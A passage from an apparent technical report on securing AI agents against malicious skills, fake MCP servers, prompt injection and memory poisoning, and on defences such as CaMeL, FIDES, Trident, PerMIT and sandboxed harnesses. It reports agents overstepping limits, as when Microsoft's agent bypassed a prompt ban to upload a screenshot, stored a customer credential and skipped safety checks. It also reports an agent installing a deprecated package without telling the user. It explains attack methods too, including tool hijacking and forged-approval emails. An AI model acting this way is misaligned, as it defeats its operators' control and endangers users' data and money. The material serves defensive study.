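A developer who reads the PDF skill's own file learns about B, D and H, but the other four appear only in the lower layers. Without a sandbox, code from any author from A to G can do whatever the agent's account can do.

The skill author's row can also represent B to G under the stopping rule from the search for trusted parties, provided that the company confines the whole skill as one unit. A sandbox would confine the code but wouldn't stop the instructions in D's and F's skills from reaching the model, so the company would also have to inspect those instructions or keep them out of the agent's prompt.

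Company H needs its own row. It receives scanned invoices and returns the text it claims they contain. Even if the sandbox lets the skill contact only H, H can still copy the prices or replace an account number. With H included, 14 parties instead of 13 can misdirect a payment, whatever the model does. At the illustrative 1% risk each, the yearly chance of a misdirected payment rises from 12.2% to 13.1%.

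Author E may need a row too. If the purchase-order server uses the same temporary-file package, E can alter both the invoice total that the skill extracts and the order total that the server returns. A check that compares the two totals would then pass.

### Tools that take data from other tools

Even if every tool ran in its own sandbox, data could still pass between tools through the model. The model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions of all the available tools, and it can copy one tool's result into its call to another. One tool's author can therefore influence when the agent uses another tool and what data that tool receives.

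*Les Dissonances*, which Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, showed how a malicious tool can exploit this. The tool's description claims that the agent needs it just before or just after some popular tool. One example targets a YouTube search tool that expects a search phrase and a number, separated by a comma. The malicious tool's description says that it prepares this input, so the agent calls it first. It produces the right format, but it also sends the user's search to the attacker's server. If the search concerns a certain election candidate, the server returns a phrase about a scandal instead, and the genuine tool then searches for that.

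The researchers built a program, Chord, that writes malicious tools to match a target and tests them on a working agent. They used it on 66 real tools from the collections of two agent frameworks, LangChain and Llama-Index:

- At least 75% of the targets were open to hijacking, meaning that Chord could get its own tool called alongside them.
- Among those, Chord could collect data from 72% and corrupt the data of 68%.

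Multiplying these figures shows that Chord could collect data from about 54% of the 66 tools and corrupt the data of about 51%. Li and colleagues also found that existing protections were ineffective when added to the agents.

These percentages apply only once the deployer has installed the malicious tool, and they don't measure how often such attacks have happened. The researchers consider installation realistic because LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools, and a malicious one could go unnoticed among them.

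Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a currency converter whose description says to provide "the full invoice and matching order, to select the correct rate". The converter only does arithmetic, and it neither has nor needs access to the purchase-order server. If the model follows the description, it sends the prices to the converter itself, and the converter's author is then singly trusted to keep them private.

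### Cloned skills

Deployers also install the wrong component in the first place. Most of the research on this comes from security companies that sell related products. Their accounts of particular attacks are detailed, but their largest numbers often are not counts of victims.

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the security company Zenity's Zenity Labs, describes how an attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, in July 2026. The attacker published the copies under a similar publisher name on skills.sh, a registry operated by the cloud company Vercel. The copies were harmless at first, and users installed them. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious command to a setup guide that an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip.

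The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. Several of them referred the agent to another skill, which referred it to the setup guide. A command in that guide downloaded a program that searched more than 100 places for passwords and keys and sent what it found to the attacker. A reviewer who read only the skill the user requested would have seen nothing wrong.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called them downloads in its headline, but the total is a poor measure of how many victims there were. According to Zenity Labs, it is the sum of several skills' counters, not a count of separate users. Individual skills repeatedly showed nearly 300,000 installations, so someone who installed the whole family may have been counted several times. The total also includes installations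 from before the attack, and an agent that never opened the setup guide wouldn't have run its command.

The malicious skills took much longer to catch than two malicious Python packages that the same attacker published on PyPI. Researchers spotted one package in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks and appeared on its list of trending skills. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar notes that users must delete any installed copies themselves.

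### Counterfeit MCP servers

Other attackers publish a lookalike server and wait for someone to find it. The publisher of postmark-mcp copied a genuine email server and added one line. Koi Security exposed the copy when it had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*.

Newer counterfeit servers work even if the agent never calls a tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on two servers presented as tools for traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. Apiiro, an application security company, published its research on the servers on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026).

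A user had to copy one of the servers from GitHub and add it to an agent's settings. As soon as the agent started the server, a hidden task began downloading malware that, among other things, replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attacker's. The server ran with the user's own permissions and started the task before the first tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would have been too late to stop the task from starting. A scanner that checks package registries would also have missed the servers, because users copied them directly from GitHub.

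The attackers made their projects look popular and well maintained. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be fake. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code. One of the attackers' projects came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro ran. The operation's 36 projects also included trading bots and wallet tools, so fake MCP servers alone may have come first less often. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but Apiiro didn't report how many victims there were and doesn't treat the money as a measure of their losses.

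The security vendor Island found more than 800 fake skills and MCP servers on GitHub from an earlier wave that peaked in April 2026. Island's *AgentBaiting* reports that public registries and catalogues listed them more than 600 times. It also warns that an agent searching for a new capability can find one of these projects without any person choosing it.

### Abandoned servers that models remember

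An agent can also pick an unsuitable server without searching. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research by Glow Labs, part of the vendor Glow Security. A developer asks the agent to "set up a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent installs an old example server from Anthropic, which has archived the code and no longer fixes it.

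Glow Labs reviewed transcripts in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent seemed to have taken the server's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for it. This is evidence that users rarely choose the abandoned servers that agents install or suggest. It doesn't show how often agents choose such servers, because the researchers looked only at sessions where this had happened. The pattern appeared in several coding agents and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

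Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) offers a likely reason. Training data may contain ten years of tutorials and code for an old tool but only a few months of material on its replacement. MCP dates from 2024, so abandoned MCP servers are much newer than such tools, but a model can easily have learned about them before their replacements existed. The people who wrote about those servers and the trainer who chose the data can therefore affect which other parties a deployer depends on.

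Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server run any command on the user's machine, even though the user has approved only web browsing. The maintainers told Glow Labs that they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it. Zorz reports no known attacks using these flaws.

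According to Glow Labs, the abandoned packages have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Many of these downloads may be automated systems fetching the same package repeatedly, but a number this large suggests that the servers are still widely used. The servers can also be missing from a bill of materials, because the agent starts them with npx, a command that fetches and runs a package without adding it to the project's dependency file.

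Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it may not help. In one session, the agent checked npm, received the notice "This package is deprecated" and installed the package anyway, without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that harnesses refuse abandoned servers, but points out that this would protect everyone only if every harness did it. A single deployer needs only its own harness to refuse them, and can also give the agent the exact address and version of the server to use.

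## When does a source of data become a trusted party?

The company lists the invoice agent's suppliers and the publishers of the web pages the agent reads as trusted parties because the agent acts on what they write. They install nothing on the agent's machine, and the company wants only information from them. The harm they can do depends on which decisions the company lets the agent base on their text.

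### Three powers of a source

| Power | Proper use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | The PDF skill's directions for reading a table | A line in an email telling the agent to send out the price list |
| Supplying facts | A supplier's statement that it has delivered the goods | A false statement, so that the company pays for goods it never received |
| Choosing values | The amount on an invoice | A thief's account number in an otherwise correct payment |

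*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) uses the term "parameter poisoning" for attacks in which the agent calls the tool that the user wanted, but with a value that an attacker supplied. These attacks are easy to miss because the agent does nothing unusual.

A source is a trusted party for a property if someone could break that property by misusing one of the source's powers. Suppose a supplier's email could affect only the amount of a payment, and the account number came from elsewhere. The sender could then overcharge the company but couldn't direct the money to a thief's account, so the company wouldn't have to trust the sender to prevent that.

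### Prompt injection

Prompt injection lets a source instruct the agent when the deployer meant that source to supply only facts or values. In the EchoLeak attack, for example, Copilot only needed to summarise an outsider's email, but hidden instructions in the email made Copilot disclose text from another message.

Models are vulnerable because they receive the user's request and the outsider's email as one sequence of tokens. The security researcher Ariel Fogel explained at a conference that no reliable mechanism makes a model give one part of that sequence more authority than another (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infosecurity Europe*, 2026). A common proposal is to have another model screen the text, but Willison (2022), a programmer who wrote about the problem early on, was "very confident" that adding more AI was the wrong approach.

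A deployer can't forbid all outside instructions either, because agents need some of them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the requests that coding agents send to their models and found that the definitions of 20 tools made up 77.4% of Claude Code's request (57,346 of 74,078 characters). These definitions included directions on how to behave. Those tools came with the agent, but MCP servers add their own descriptions, and some agents also load instruction files from the folder they are working in. Even ordinary documents must have some influence, because retrieving material is of little value unless it affects the answer (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

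Websites have a similar problem, because a typical page loads scripts from advertisers and other outside companies. But web developers can separate code from data. *Prompt Injections and a demo* (2024) describes two ways to do this: templates that encode a visitor's text so that the browser won't run it, and Content-Security-Policy, a browser control that lets a site restrict which scripts may run. A harness can also label a passage as data, but the label is only more text, so the model may still follow instructions in the passage.

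A web page may also contain advertisements and embedded services whose suppliers neither the visitor nor the site's operator knows in advance (*What It Is, Not What It Says*, 2026). An agent that reads a reputable news site may therefore be reading text from an unknown advertiser.

### Who can write to the source?

The deployer can judge each source of data, like each component, by who can change it. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) classifies an email agent's reading tools this way. Tools that fetch contacts and drafts are trusted because the email program manages that data itself, while tools that read messages and attachments are untrusted because outsiders write that content.

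Whether a source is a trusted party can change after the agent first reads it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution". The agent's memory file linked to the document, which outsiders could still edit on GitHub. Someone later added "holidays" that prescribed certain behaviour, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed users from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. Checking the document when the agent saved the link would not have caught these instructions, because they had not yet been added.

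Other agents can pass on text from sources that the deployer never considered. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants an injection in a database. One agent reads the database and reports to a coordinating agent, so the attacker's text reaches the coordinator even though the coordinator never opens the database.

### Can the model judge for itself?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that training models to recognise suspicious text can't fully solve prompt injection, because many harmful messages contain nothing suspicious. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, and the two emails in each pair differed in a single clause. One falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other made an ordinary request. Two widely used injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling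 them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then had one model write emails to trick another. The user had asked the target, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only to read emails, and the attacker tried to make it send one. The attacker knew the target's standing instructions and could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. The same emails, unchanged, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may resist these emails, but the researchers also give a general argument.

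Suppose a supplier's email gives a new bank account. Either the supplier has changed banks, or a thief has got into its mailbox and written exactly the same email. If the agent has no other evidence, it must pay with the same probability p in both cases. It refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − p and pays a thief with probability p, so the two error rates add up to 1, however capable the model is.

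Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that this trade-off exists whenever an agent can't distinguish a proper request from an improper one. They don't prove that every agent faces such requests, because that depends on what the agent can verify. They suggest that the agent check claims against outside records, verify the sender's identity cryptographically, or ask the user.

Clear instructions can still prevent some mistakes. In another of their tests, a colleague's email asked for one authorised action and one unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of cases, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

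Some defences let the model read everything and then check its actions. Sequeira and Iqbal record where each value in a tool call came from, compare the call with the agent's past behaviour, and refer doubtful calls to another model. Their system blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. In *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues use the model's attention weights to find the passage that led to a tool call, then check whether its author had the authority to give that instruction. Their method caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of authorised ones. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past either check, as they would with a monitor that is right 99% of the time.

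### Using a source without obeying it

The reply to the impossibility argument is that a system can be safe even if its model makes mistakes, as long as ordinary code limits what those mistakes can do. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. One plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't act.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads the data. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an email, the reading model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with tags recording where it came from and who may see it. An injection can change the value but can't add a step to the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives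 the example of a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted tag wherever the program uses it, so a rule can block anything from being sent to it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also label every value in their system, FIDES. In its simplest form, a value is either trusted or untrusted. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the value. If A, B and C can write x, and B, C and D can write y, then anything made from both has the label

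{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

For secrets, a value's label lists the parties permitted to read it. When two values are combined, only parties permitted to read both may read the result. A label can also list a value's writers, and the agent can calculate this list as it works. The label on an account number copied from an email would list the supplier and the email provider, while the label on one from the company's register would list only the clerk.

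FIDES hides untrusted values from its planner by replacing them with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also read the contents, but the rules then stop it from taking important actions that require trusted input.

Both designs have difficulty when an email legitimately determines what to do next. CaMeL has to write its program before reading the email, and FIDES has to read it and lose the right to act. *Trident* (2026) tries to let the email have a limited influence. Its main example is a caterer's invoice with false bank details, so it applies easily to the invoice agent:

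1. Before the agent opens any email, a policy model writes rules for the task. It sees the company's request, the tool definitions and a root policy, which is a set of limits written by an administrator. One rule might allow a single payment of up to $5,000, provided that the account comes from a supplier's record on file.
2. The email arrives. The monitor, which is ordinary code, stores the text and gives the planner only a handle, such as h1.
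3. The planner sends the reader a form to fill in. Does h1 contain an invoice? Which supplier on file sent it? What is the amount? The reader sees the email but has no tools.
4. The monitor shows the planner only answers that come from a fixed list, such as "yes" or the name of a known supplier. The amount comes back as another handle, h2.
5. The planner looks up the supplier's record, and the monitor inserts the account from that record into the payment rule.
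6. The planner proposes the payment, and the monitor checks where each value came from. It accepts an untrusted amount below the limit. It refuses any account taken from the email.

If the root policy allows a call but the rules for the task do not, the monitor asks a person to approve it and shows which values are untrusted. Calls that break the root policy fail without anyone being asked. The policy model never receives the planner's requests or any tool results, because an attacker could use them to get looser rules. In the same tests, Progent, a defence whose policy model does read tool results, let through 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks when the tester approved every update.

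### How much can an attacker still influence?

Trident measures the planner's exposure in bits. An answer with n possible values costs log₂ n bits. A yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit and a choice among three suppliers costs 1.58, so the form above costs 2.58 bits and allows six combinations of answers. The administrator sets one budget, β, for answers and another, σ, for reports of whether an action succeeded. With everything else fixed, an attacker can cause at most

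2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the sequence at all. The researchers proved this result and checked the proof by computer. They also proved that every action the agent carries out is within the root policy, whatever the models output.

The limit on sequences is loose in practice. The typical run in the researchers' harder test used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for reports, and even 24 bits allow 16.8 million sequences. The researchers set the budgets too high to affect any run, so they attribute their results to the hidden text, the rules and the approvals. The guarantee about the root policy is more useful to a deployer. It should also confine a dishonest API router, which could forge the planner's output but couldn't make the monitor break the root policy.

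The monitor, the approval screen and the root policy make up Trident's trusted computing base, which includes none of the three models. As with *AGATE*, however, the guarantees depend on more than the declared base. They assume that tools work correctly and report their sources accurately, so the developer of the purchase-order server would still be a trusted party. The guarantees also don't cover secrets, so a supplier could learn something about prices from the agent's actions, and separate rules must restrict who may receive the price list.

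### Attack success and completed tasks

In Costa and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injected instructions. FIDES carried out 21 without its rules and none with them. The rules also blocked legitimate work. Without an attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of the tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following the instructions in it, which its rules are meant to prevent.

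*Trident* compares all three designs on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks. In 43 of these, the agent can't plan every step until it reads the text that contains the injection. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 under attack. Where a defence required approval, the tester approved every request.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed |
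|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 56.9% | 68.1% | 20.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 3.1% | 46.0% | 6.5% | 36.6% |
| Trident | 0.1% | 64.0% | 4.1% | 54.2% |

CaMeL and FIDES stop nearly every attack but complete few tasks whose plan depends on the data. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs on ReplanInject, its rules blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. Trident completes more of these tasks and lets more attacks through if nobody reads the approval requests. When a reviewer rejected every request showing the attacker's call, no attack on ReplanInject succeeded against Trident or against FIDES with approvals.

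Trident's lead depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of the ReplanInject tasks and Trident completed 64.4%. Trident's developers also designed ReplanInject, and they chose older models because the newest ones resist the injections in these benchmarks. Their completion rates for FIDES are lower than those in the FIDES paper, which used a different model. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

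Trident issued about one approval request per attacked ReplanInject run. With GPT-4.1, each run cost about 10 cents, compared with about 1 cent for an undefended agent. The strongest attack designed against Trident presented the thief's value as a correction to the payment the user wanted. It succeeded in 10.0% of runs when the tester approved everything, and every success involved an approval request that showed the attacker's call.

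### Stored memory

If an agent saves notes between tasks, one malicious email can affect its later tasks. In Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for such attacks, a single tool result adds an instruction to the agent's notes, where it stays inactive until a later session. By then the instruction appears to be the agent's own note.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to memory. It treats only what the user types and what has been confirmed as trusted. Everything else that enters memory stays untrusted, and the main agent receives only a handle to it. A separate reader with no tools can search the notes. Before the agent can read an untrusted value or use it in a sensitive action, a confirmation gate shows a person or another model the exact value, its source and the user's original request, and that person or model accepts or rejects the value.

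The researchers proved that no value can reach a sensitive tool unless the user typed it or someone confirmed it for that tool. On Trojan Hippo, attacks on undefended memory succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of memory. With PerMIT, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time when the gate accepted everything, and never when a model checked each request. Performance on harmless tasks didn't drop much. When each model did its own checking, average scores ranged from 83% to 93%, compared with 68% to 99% for the best undefended memory. PerMIT also had a more capable reader, which may account for some of the good scores. Nobody has yet tested PerMIT against an attacker who keeps adapting the text to the checking model.

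A confirmation in PerMIT covers an exact value and a tool, but not the purpose or other details of the call. If a clerk confirms supplier A's account for the payment tool, the agent could later pay supplier B's invoice to that account without asking again. To prevent this, the invoice agent would need an additional rule that ties each account to one supplier.

PerMIT also lets many users share confirmed notes, so later users don't have to check them again. In simulations, the risk of accepting a poisoned note rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. Ten confirmations from agents that use the same model may therefore provide much less assurance than ten independent confirmations.

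### False facts

None of these designs can establish that a statement is true. In PerMIT, "trusted" means that a value has an approved origin, and Jiang and colleagues state that it doesn't mean the value is correct. Trident's monitor checks whether an answer has the right form, so it can't distinguish a false "yes" from a true one.

One test in *Trident* shows both the protection and its limit. A user wanted equipment by 10 October and asked the agent to pay the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. Harbor Equipment offered it for 74.20 with delivery on 9 October, and Meadow Equipment for 51.00 with delivery on 14 October. An attacker had added a note to Harbor's offer with a different bank account. In all three runs, an undefended agent paid the attacker, while Trident paid the account that Harbor had used before.

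Suppose Harbor had lied about its delivery date. The reader would correctly report what the offer promised, the planner would choose Harbor, and every check would pass. The user would pay 74.20 instead of 51.00 for equipment that arrived late. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) uses the term "branch steering" for a deliberate version of this. The attacker gives the agent false information so that it takes the harmful one of two permitted paths, without adding any action to the plan.

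A rule can limit the cost of a false fact, for example by capping payments, but detecting one requires evidence from somewhere else.

### A supplier's new bank account

Suppose the invoice agent receives an email from a supplier's real mailbox. The invoice matches the purchase order, and the email asks for payment to a new account. The table compares five ways of choosing which account to pay. It considers only the email provider, the clerk who keeps the register of accounts, and the people who can use the supplier's mailbox.

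| How the company chooses the account | Who could misdirect the payment alone |
|---|---|
| The model reads the email and fills in the account | Anyone who can use the mailbox; the email provider |
| A separate reader extracts the account, and the rules let the planner use it | Anyone who can use the mailbox; the email provider |
| The agent takes it from the register, which the clerk updates from such emails | Anyone who can use the mailbox; the email provider; the clerk |
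| The agent takes it from the register, which the clerk updates only after phoning the supplier | The clerk |
| The invoice and the register must agree, and the clerk phones before any update | None of them |

Separating the planner from the reader keeps the agent from following instructions in the email, but in the second row the email's contents still determine which account is used. In the third row, the number comes from a company record, which looks safer, but the clerk copied it from the same email, so the company still has only one source.

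The phone call adds a second source. It also means the impossibility argument no longer holds in this case, because a supplier that has changed banks will give a different answer from one whose mailbox a thief is using. Under the fourth row, the clerk can still divert a payment alone. Trident's payment rule has the same risk if one person maintains the supplier records. Requiring the invoice and the register to agree removes this risk, as long as the clerk can't also release payments that fail the comparison.

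The second source must be independent of the first. The clerk should call a number that the company recorded before the email arrived, since a thief could put a false number in the email's signature. The agent's web search isn't enough, because a thief can publish a page as easily as send an email. Its memory isn't enough either if it saved the new account from an earlier message. Trident guards against this by treating anything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted.

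With an independent call and the comparison in place, a thief with access to the mailbox also needs help from the clerk or whoever answers the supplier's phone. The minimal failure sets become {mailbox user, clerk} and {mailbox user, phone answerer}, and the email provider can replace the mailbox user in either. A supplier employee who handles both the mailbox and the phone can still divert the payment alone. The company can prevent this by confirming the change with a second person at the supplier.

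## Which settings and access controls keep a party out?

The clerk's register stops everyone who handles an invoice from choosing where the money goes. Those parties might still give the agent orders, supply code it runs, receive its data, act with its permissions, or leave something behind that affects later tasks. A deployer can remove each of these powers separately, as long as the agent can't access the software that enforces the limits.

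### Why a written instruction isn't enough

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never upload invoices", only makes an upload less likely. Microsoft describes four incidents with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. None of them involved an attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to disk.
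- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet. The prompt had forbidden this, but the network allowed it.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the credential in its memory, with a reminder that it must not use it.
- It was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because it remembered a similar case that had been safe.

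Microsoft's first design kept the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code on one machine. A check on that machine could inspect a command before it ran, but the agent could also read, change or stop the check. Microsoft therefore moved the harness to a separate environment from the tools and model-written code, which now run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can install packages and start programs inside the microVM, but it can't reach the harness's files, and the network blocks any outgoing connection that the policy doesn't permit.

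Microsoft gives no measurements of how well this works, and it still finds gaps. It has closed one that let the agent take a blocked action through another tool.

### Permissions in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* applies the same principle to each operation. Being able to see a tool doesn't give an agent the right to use it. When an agent process p makes a request r, the system carries it out only if every part of this condition holds:

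permit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ capability(p, r) ∧ task(p, r) ∧ approval(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ operation(r)

The system allows a request only if the process making it is running and holds a capability, a record that grants particular rights over one resource. A capability can expire or allow a fixed number of uses, and a process can pass on only the same rights or narrower ones. The request must also fall within the limits set for the task, satisfy a fixed policy or get a person's approval, fit the remaining budget, and use one of the system's defined operations. All of these conditions are required, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability.

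Sending data out requires a further check. The system labels data by sensitivity and source, and looks up the recipient in a registry that the model can't edit. A person can authorise a single release of some sensitive data, valid only for that exact content and recipient.

Suppose the invoice agent loads a skill with an "export price list" tool because of a supplier's email. The tool appears in the model's list, but any call to it fails because the agent has no capability to send files.

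Agent libOS's stated trusted computing base includes the system's own managers, the software that configures them, approved extensions, the services that carry out operations, the Python interpreter, the database and the operating system. It also includes the person who approves requests and anyone with direct access to the database. It excludes the model's output, skills and any code the agent writes. A deployer who adopts Agent libOS no longer has to trust skill authors to respect permissions, but must trust the people behind every component in the base.

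The developers ran 33 scripted tasks on the full system, on versions with one protection missing, and on simpler designs.

| Version | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without narrower rights for child processes | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Without separate namespaces | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Simple wrapper around the tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
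| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |

Asking for confirmation in a wrapper didn't prevent a single unauthorised effect. The developers say this is because a check has to happen where the operation touches the resource. But they wrote the tests and deliberately kept the wrappers simple, so the gap is weak evidence about competing products. These runs didn't use a model, but all 12 further runs with a real model were safe and completed their tasks. Removing approval of individual operations had no effect on safety in the scripted tasks, so the test gives no evidence of what that protection adds.

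### Who may give orders

An authenticated command channel accepts instructions only from people whose identity the harness has verified, for example through the company's sign-in system. The deployer lists who may use it, and the harness treats text from any other source as data. The model may still follow an instruction in that data, so the list must also determine which tools and permissions each task receives.

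Access controls matter most when several people share an agent. Without them, someone with few rights may get the agent to use its own greater rights for them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. In Microsoft's design, the requester's role determines which tools the harness loads, which memory the agent can read or write, and which credentials it can use. The agent can have fewer rights than the requester but never more.

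Approvals need the same protection, because an attacker can write "the manager has approved this" in an email. *AGATE* accepts an approval only if it arrives as an event from the harness's own approval screen. Operators can also disable user approvals, which helps if the user might be the attacker.

Authentication shows which account sent an order, but not who was using the account. The company must therefore trust its sign-in provider and anyone who can recover an account on the list.

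### Allowlists, denylists and pinning

A denylist permits everything except what is listed, while an allowlist permits only what is listed. If someone publishes a new malicious MCP server, an allowlist already excludes it, but the agent can run it under a denylist until somebody adds it. With an allowlist, somebody must approve each legitimate addition.

Denylists also miss other ways of doing what they block. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with "curl", a program for fetching web pages, but misses the same program when the agent calls it by its full path. Anthropic also notes that shell commands can still reach any address when Claude Code's own web-fetching tool is blocked. An allowlist of domains at the network level covers all these routes.

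Losing an entry from an allowlist blocks something useful, while losing one from a denylist lets something harmful through. To guard against the second problem, according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, if an administrator's list of forbidden domains has an invalid entry, Claude Code also suspends the administrator's list of permitted domains until someone corrects the entry.

An allowlist's effectiveness also depends on how it identifies a party. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers administrators a "Registry only" option, which GitHub describes as allowing only servers from their company's registry to run. The option compares server IDs, and GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that the option can't yet prevent developers from installing other servers. For stricter control, GitHub recommends an allowlist based on addresses.

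Programs that read the same policy can also enforce it differently. When GitHub published *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), the VS Code editor blocked unlisted servers, but Visual Studio ran every server regardless of the policy. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* still warns that some settings don't apply to every program. An administrator can test each program by trying to start an unlisted server in it.

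The code behind a name or an address can change. Pinning guards against this by accepting only one exact version, usually identified by its hash. For the invoice agent, the company can copy the PDF skill's scripts, review them, and have the harness refuse any file whose hash doesn't match the reviewed copy. The skill site's operator then can't change what the agent runs. However, a reviewed version can turn out to have flaws, and some components can't be pinned.

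OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each approved tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. Any action that an update adds should stay unavailable until the owner has reviewed it.

### Sandboxing approved code

Approved code can still be malicious, so the deployer should also limit what it can reach. A sandbox can restrict the code's access to files, network connections and other programs. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let code escape.

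Many agents come with a sandbox, but McKerchar found in spring 2026 that users often had to turn it on themselves (*Inside the lethal trifecta*). McKerchar adds that a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of the access an agent needs for its work. If the sandbox contains a password and allows internet access, the agent can still leak the password.

The PDF scripts can run with no network access and no files except the one PDF they are given, and return a form with the supplier, order number, account and amount. The scripts' author could still make them return a false account number but couldn't use them to send the prices anywhere.

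### What administrators can enforce in Claude Code and Codex

A company can't rely on allowlists and sandboxes if users or agents can switch them off. Managed settings are meant to prevent this. An administrator deploys them centrally, and they override the settings in a user's or project's files. The table compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, as OpenAI's *Managed configuration* described it in June 2026.

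| Control | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | Allowlist; users can add entries unless the administrator locks it | Name must match, and so must the command or address; an empty list disables all servers |
| Network access | Domain allowlist in the sandbox, with an optional lock | Domain allowlist in the sandbox, with an optional lock (experimental) |
| Reading files | Administrator can block chosen paths | Administrator can block chosen paths, but on Windows the block doesn't cover programs started from the shell |
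| Running without approval | Administrator can disable the mode that bypasses permission checks | Administrator can forbid the "never ask" and full-access modes |
| Central policy can't be downloaded | Uses the last copy, or none on a new machine; a setting makes it exit instead | Uses an unexpired copy, or continues without the central policy |

Both agents can also read a policy file stored on the machine, which is safer for an unattended agent because the policy doesn't depend on a download. Anthropic notes that a local administrator can edit the file, so the agent should run under an account without administrator rights. That account must still be able to read the file, because Claude Code starts without a policy if the operating system denies access to the file and no other source supplies one.

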